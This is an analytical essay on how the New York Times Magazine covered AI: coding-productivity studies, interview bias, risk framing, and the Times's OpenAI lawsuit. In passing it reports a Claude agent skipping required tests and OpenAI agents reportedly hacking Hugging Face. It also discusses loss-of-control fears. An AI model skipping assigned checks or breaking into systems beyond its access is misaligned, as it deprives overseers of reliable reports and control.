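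The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. This fits what Thompson heard about developers barely programming. The median request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use.

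It is less clear how much of this gain came from AI. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, and the company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects. Estimates of the average effect ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was only 12% and not statistically significant.

Human review didn't keep up as the company's total number of pull requests tripled, because its pool of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers had to reverse didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse, but that measure could miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

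This partly supports Capps, because deciding whether to trust the machine's work became the scarce skill. But the company met most of the extra demand with more machines, which would disappoint a job seeker reading about careers in trust.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked output further, through to finished software. They combined public activity by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with records of their AI use. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users might have been using AI privately.

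Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Yet developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, since those can't publish software directly. It is therefore fairer to compare the 30% increase in releases with the 140% increase in commits, which is still a large gap.

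Demirer and colleagues attribute it to bottlenecks. Finished software needs both code and human effort on tasks like review and testing, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, this gives:

output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

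If both start at 1, tripling the code raises output by 24%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, unless people also did their part faster.

The results don't fit the Jevons argument well. New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Demand may take time to catch up, and the data leave out software that companies build for themselves.

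Neither study measured jobs lost. At He's company, total pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number per active developer rose 2.1 times, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by roughly half. Some of them were managers returning to programming. One company is also weak evidence about an industry that has laid off more than 700,000 people in four years. KUOW's *Software development in the age of AI* attributes most of those layoffs to overhiring during the pandemic and rising interest rates.

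### What interviews add, and who gets interviewed

Pull request counts don't measure what the work means to the person doing it. Anil Dash, another of Thompson's interviewees, told him that in coding, language models "take away the drudgery and leave the human, soulful parts to you". Dash's own essay, *What do coders do after AI?* (2026), was gloomier. He wrote of "real grief" among people who had spent decades learning to write elegant code and would now spend their time describing what they wanted and testing the results.

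LSE's *Will AI replace coders?* reports a related worry about responsibility. A database manager interviewed for it insisted on being answerable for the final product, which is hard for someone who didn't write it and doesn't fully understand it. He et al. found that the median reviewer's approvals without comment had roughly doubled. Interviews like this one suggest why that might trouble the reviewers, even if nothing breaks.

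People judge their own speed less reliably. Dubach describes a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 real tasks, some with AI and some without. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is still a reason to treat a remark like Beck's as good evidence of renewed enthusiasm and weaker evidence of how much more he produces.

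The coders a reporter interviews may not be typical. Dash divides coders into a larger, quieter group, for whom programming is a stable and well-paid job, and a smaller, more visible one, including himself, who started young and still program on nights and weekends. He expects employers to cut the first group ruthlessly. The interviewees Willison names (himself, Dash, Thomas Ptacek and Steve Yegge) are all well known for writing or speaking about technology. They are easy to find and have a lot to say, but they are more likely to belong to the second group.

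Suppose two-thirds of coders belong to the quiet group, and 30% of the quiet group and 80% of the visible group are optimistic about AI. Overall, 47% of coders are optimistic. If three-quarters of a reporter's interviewees come from the visible group, 68% of the interviewees will be optimistic. Interviewing 700 people instead of 70 wouldn't correct this overestimate if the reporter found them the same way.

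Drawing names at random from company payrolls would help, but it would require employers' cooperation and miss everyone already laid off. Some employees would also be careful about what they said. An Apple engineer told Thompson that having the computer write the code "strips you of" the fun and fulfillment, but asked not to be named because he feared getting into trouble for criticizing Apple's embrace of AI. Willison took this as a sign that an unknown number of other critics were keeping quiet.

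## How the features frame AI risk

By choosing whom to interview, Thompson also chose a frame. A story's frame sets out what the problem is, what causes it, who may speak about it and what should be done. If a chatbot gave a patient bad medical advice, one reporter might trace the mistake to poor training data and ask computer scientists how to fix it, while another might blame the company for releasing the chatbot too early and ask lawyers about liability. Both stories could be accurate but leave readers worried about different things.

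Writers on AI discuss at least four risks. People might lose control of AI systems, which at worst could lead to human extinction. A few companies or governments might gain too much power by controlling the technology. AI might produce false or biased output, and it might take people's jobs. Reducing one risk can increase another. For example, if a company lets anyone download a powerful model, it gives up some of its power, but nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

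The table shows who raises each risk in the magazine's features, as far as outside accounts show. It includes David Marchese's December 2022 interview with the computer scientist Yejin Choi, although an interview isn't strictly a feature, and The New York Times' *Chatbots Are Pushing Us Toward a Post-Human Internet* (2026), which is about what happens when chatbots start talking to one another. A blank cell means that no account shows whether the feature raises that risk.

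| Feature | Loss of control | Concentrated power | False or biased output | Lost work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter cover story, 1983 | | | | |
| Lewis-Kraus on Google Translate, 2016 | | | | |
| Johnson on GPT-3, 2022 | Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking | Johnson, on the worries of OpenAI's founders | Johnson | |
| Marchese's interview with Choi, 2022 | | | | Choi, who doubts it for magazine editors |
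| Wasik on historians, 2025 | | | | |
| Capps on new jobs, 2025 | | | | Capps |
| Kriss on chatbots' prose, 2025 | | | | |
| Thompson on programmers, 2026 | | | Thompson and developers | Thompson and developers |
| Chatbots talking to chatbots, 2026 | | | | |

Johnson's feature is the only one known to discuss loss of control, and none of the five from 2025 and 2026 appears to be mainly about AI safety. Some complaints, such as Kriss's about the way chatbots write, don't fit any column.

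### Johnson on the founding of OpenAI

Johnson's treatment of risk is the best documented, because the blog New Savanna quotes it at length. After discussing GPT-3 and related technology, Johnson turns to a private dinner in July 2015 at a hotel on Sand Hill Road in Silicon Valley. By then, neural networks were finally working well. A University of Toronto group had built AlexNet, which recognized objects in photographs far more accurately than earlier networks. Google had hired AlexNet's creators and bought the AI company DeepMind. But the public was turning against big technology companies for their near-monopolies and spreading conspiracy theories.

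Warnings about AI itself were also reaching a wide audience. Nick Bostrom of Oxford University had published *Superintelligence*, a book of scenarios in which advanced AI departs from human interests. In late 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Johnson combined the two fears, writing that the new algorithms "might end up destroying humanity itself" and that a few giant companies seemed likely to control them.

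In Johnson's account, the guests wanted to avoid both the kind of harm social media had done and long-term threats to humanity's existence. Their main idea was that safe AI would require new forms of governance, new incentives, and the involvement of more of the people it affected. Sam Altman, then at the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Greg Brockman, who had recently left the payments company Stripe, took up the idea. The group announced OpenAI in December 2015.

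Bostrom and Hawking were warning about machines that nobody could control, but Johnson used their warnings mainly to explain why it matters who controls the machines. The forecasts convinced the founders, he wrote, that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities) would place "an astonishing amount of power, and moral burden" in its inventors' hands. A company that can control its AI might still use it badly, which is a separate problem from being unable to control it. A better owner would help with the second problem only indirectly, for instance by being more willing to slow down. The passages New Savanna quotes don't explain how an AI might escape control or how anyone could prevent it.

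The features examine power more closely. Johnson reported the hopes of OpenAI's founders but also gave readers a reason to doubt them. OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to keep AI out of the hands of a few rich companies, but it created a for-profit partner because computing was so expensive, and so came to need money on a scale similar to theirs.

He then asked how more people could have a say in the technology. Volunteers might be able to compete if computing became cheap enough. A loose group of programmers called EleutherAI had already released a free language model, GPT-NeoX, though it was much weaker than GPT-3. Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of current AI methods, proposed an international effort modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

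Marcus's proposal for a CERN for AI answers Johnson's question, since governments would share control, but Marcus argued for it as a way to make AI more capable. He told Johnson that without global coordination AI might "remain narrow, disjoint and superficial". Someone with no fear of AI could make the same argument. A CERN for AI would still need a way to keep its own systems under control.

The blog New Savanna admired the feature but dismissed as "nonsense" the idea that computers might become self-aware and then make themselves ever smarter. It attributed progress to people learning more about the technology and about intelligence. People still direct AI research, but the dismissal now looks overconfident, because Lewis-Kraus's account of Anthropic suggests that AI already does part of the work of building AI.

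### Hype, fear and daily nuisances

Choi, who researches how to give AI common sense and ethical reasoning, thought in December 2022 that both the excitement and the fear were somewhat overdone. Organikos' *An Intelligible Conversation About Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes the interview, in which Choi complained that people generalize too hastily, seeing a program write a wonderful blog post and imagining its successor, GPT-4, as an editor at The New York Times Magazine. Choi didn't think it could replace anybody there, because it had no true understanding of the political background.

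In this frame, the problem is exaggeration and the solution is a level-headed expert. Choi's general advice holds up better than the specific reassurance. Skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at another, and this applies to frightening demonstrations as much as to impressive ones. The reassurance is weaker because a judgment about what GPT-4 would lack is little evidence about much stronger models, and being right about hype in 2022 would not make later fears wrong.

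By the time of Thompson's feature, false output had become something for workers to manage. In a passage Willison quotes, Thompson concedes that letting agents release code might seem reckless, but the developers trust tests to catch the mistakes. New Savanna's *AI as coder, reports from the trenches* (2026) describes a developer named Ebert, who scolds Claude when it fails to run all the tests and has added stern warnings to its instruction file. Thompson's feature ran under the headline "Coders Coded Their Job Away. Why Are So Many of Them Happy About It?"

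A safety researcher might see Ebert's story as a small loss of user control, since the agent skipped tests it was supposed to run and stern warnings aren't a dependable way to prevent this. Thompson's developers saw it as a nuisance, which is reasonable when a person is watching and can fix the result. The same behavior would be more serious in an agent working unsupervised on something that can't be undone.

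Power is also easy to overlook in a story about users. Dash wrote in his essay that language models were changing both the economics and the "power dynamics" of making software. Someone who has just finished a long-postponed project may not think about what happens when every programmer depends on a few companies' models.

### Fear of losing control in the wider newspaper

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) counted hopes and fears about AI across the whole Times. They searched the more than 3 million articles the newspaper published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016 and found more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read each paragraph. They judged whether it was about AI, rated its outlook on a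 five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and ticked any hopes or concerns it expressed from a fixed list.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both became much more common after 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level. Worries about jobs also increased sharply in the later years. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988.

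Concerns about AI could rise while optimism held steady because the study measured them differently. It averaged paragraph ratings to get an article's outlook, but it counted a concern if even one paragraph raised it. For example, an article with four paragraphs about AI, rated 5, 4, 4 and 2, has an average of 3.75 and counts as optimistic, even if the last paragraph warns that people may lose control of AI.

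Fear of losing control was still rare, with the workers finding 231 mentions in thirty years, in less than 3% of the paragraphs. To avoid missing rare concerns, Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if any of the three workers marked it. They tested this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, and about 81% of those marked at least once did express that concern. Requiring two workers to agree would have removed the false positives but missed 41% of the genuine cases. If the workers were equally accurate about loss of control, about 187 of the 231 mentions were genuine. False positives could inflate the total, but they would produce a rising trend only if they became more common over time. Reddit comments showed a similar rise from 2010 to 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend was peculiar to the Times.

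These results can't be treated as findings about the magazine, most simply because of the dates the study covers. It begins after the Hofstadter cover story and ends months before "The Great A.I. Awakening". The study period includes only one of the magazine's AI articles discussed so far, Lewis-Kraus's June 2015 piece on machine translation.

Even for those years, the magazine would barely affect the totals. If it supplied 2% of the paper's AI articles and 70% of the others were optimistic, the overall optimistic share would range from 68.6%, with no optimistic magazine articles, to 70.6%, with all of them optimistic. Fast and Horvitz's data included each article's section, so a separate count for the magazine was possible, but they didn't publish one.

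The study also counts a passing remark in a short news report the same as pages of argument in a feature, and it doesn't record who expressed a fear. Sometimes AI researchers did. Horvitz, who works at Microsoft, co-chaired a group of computer scientists that met at Asilomar, California, to discuss AI's long-term future. The coverage rose sharply in late 2009, after a front-page Times story about the meeting. Fast and Horvitz mention this timing but say the cause is unclear.

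### Too much industry, or too little extinction

Some critics think AI companies now have far too much influence over how people discuss AI risk. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the industry itself has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption makes people overlook data centers and AI weapons while executives get very rich. Bender says "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since its first use, in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project, and that technologists who talk about thinking machines draw on what audiences know from science fiction.

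Johnson's account of the dinner shows how this criticism could apply to a careful writer. The guests identify the danger and then found the organization that will deal with it. A history of OpenAI that begins there makes them the main characters, and the talk of extinction makes their product sound immensely powerful. Someone who is paid to label training data or lives next to a data center would begin the story elsewhere. n+1's *Large Language Muddle* (2025) connects AI to increasingly corporate universities, the weakness of American politics, and climate change, with data centers expected to account for about a tenth of US energy demand within three years.

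The criticism fits the hopeful parts of the features better than the fearful parts. Wasik opened with a skilled user of a Google tool, Capps looked for new jobs that AI might create, and many of Thompson's programmers were happy. But Bostrom and Hawking weren't selling AI, and Johnson used their warnings to question corporate power. A fear can also be justified even if it serves a company's interests.

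The opposite complaint is that the magazine has given extinction too little room. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) urged readers of The Nation to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. That article and Lennard's in The Intercept both came out on September 14, 2026. They followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". In NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), Coxon says that the systems are improving very quickly and "we don't yet know how to safely control them".

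Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported more than 110 million views of Coxon's post, and alarm among people who had just learned that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026) took up the subject on the radio soon afterward. The best argument for the complaint is that a danger this large deserves more than some background on OpenAI's founding. With about 8 billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Features also have the space to explain how an AI might escape control and what evidence would make this more or less likely, which is hard to do in a short report on a resignation.

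The odds are a weak basis for coverage, though. They are personal judgments, nobody can check them against past cases, and some of the catastrophes they cover would fall short of extinction. Multiplying a guess by an enormous loss can also make almost any speculative danger look like the most important story. It is better to begin with events that reporters can investigate. NPR's report also covers a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents. The hack doesn't show that AI will kill everyone, but a reporter doesn't need to accept anyone's odds to find out what the agents did, who noticed and why nobody stopped them sooner.

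The complaint about extinction is stronger, based on the available accounts. Only one feature is known to have discussed extinction, more than four years ago, and AI systems have become far more capable since. Fuller accounts of the other features could change this assessment. The two camps also have more in common than their headlines suggest. Coxon and Lennard both object to a few companies taking risks, or getting rich, at everyone else's expense, and Johnson's question about who should control the technology is relevant to both.

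### The Times as plaintiff and seller

The Times has a stake in the outcome of the dispute over AI companies. It sued OpenAI in December 2023, saying the company had copied millions of its articles without permission to build ChatGPT. Microsoft is also a defendant, and the Daily News, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis have brought related cases. Lennard's article therefore appeared in a publication that is also suing OpenAI.

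The main question is whether the copying was fair use, a rule of US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) describes a brief filed on October 23, 2026, in which the news organizations argue that it was not. They object both to training models on their articles and to chatbots fetching articles to answer questions. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US government took the other side on training, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability.

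A week after the publishers' brief, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supportive filings and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the company's post mentioned no filings on the publishers' side. The post also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which thinks that training was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched web pages in answers probably isn't. In early November 2026, the judge had not yet ruled on the parties' requests for a decision without a trial.

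The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works, so an award of even $100 per work would exceed $1 billion. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive". In May 2025, the Times announced a multiyear agreement to license its journalism to Amazon for AI products. A broad win for OpenAI would make such licenses harder to sell.

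The Times's interests could influence coverage in either direction, since it is suing some AI companies and taking money from another. No available evidence shows that these interests have changed what the magazine publishes. The features published since the lawsuit, with Wasik's NotebookLM user and Thompson's contented programmers, don't seem written to turn readers against AI. But they are a poor test of whether the magazine has become harder on OpenAI, because NotebookLM belongs to Google and Claude, which Ebert scolds, belongs to Anthropic, and neither company is a defendant in the Times's case.

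A better test would compare the Times with a similar newspaper that hasn't sued OpenAI. Suppose critical articles rose from 30% to 45% of the Times's coverage of OpenAI after December 2023, and from 30% to 42% of the other paper's. The lawsuit could then explain at most 3 points of the Times's 15-point increase, because the other paper's share rose 12 points without a lawsuit. The magazine publishes too few AI features for this comparison, so a researcher would have to use the whole newspaper and would again learn little about the magazine itself.
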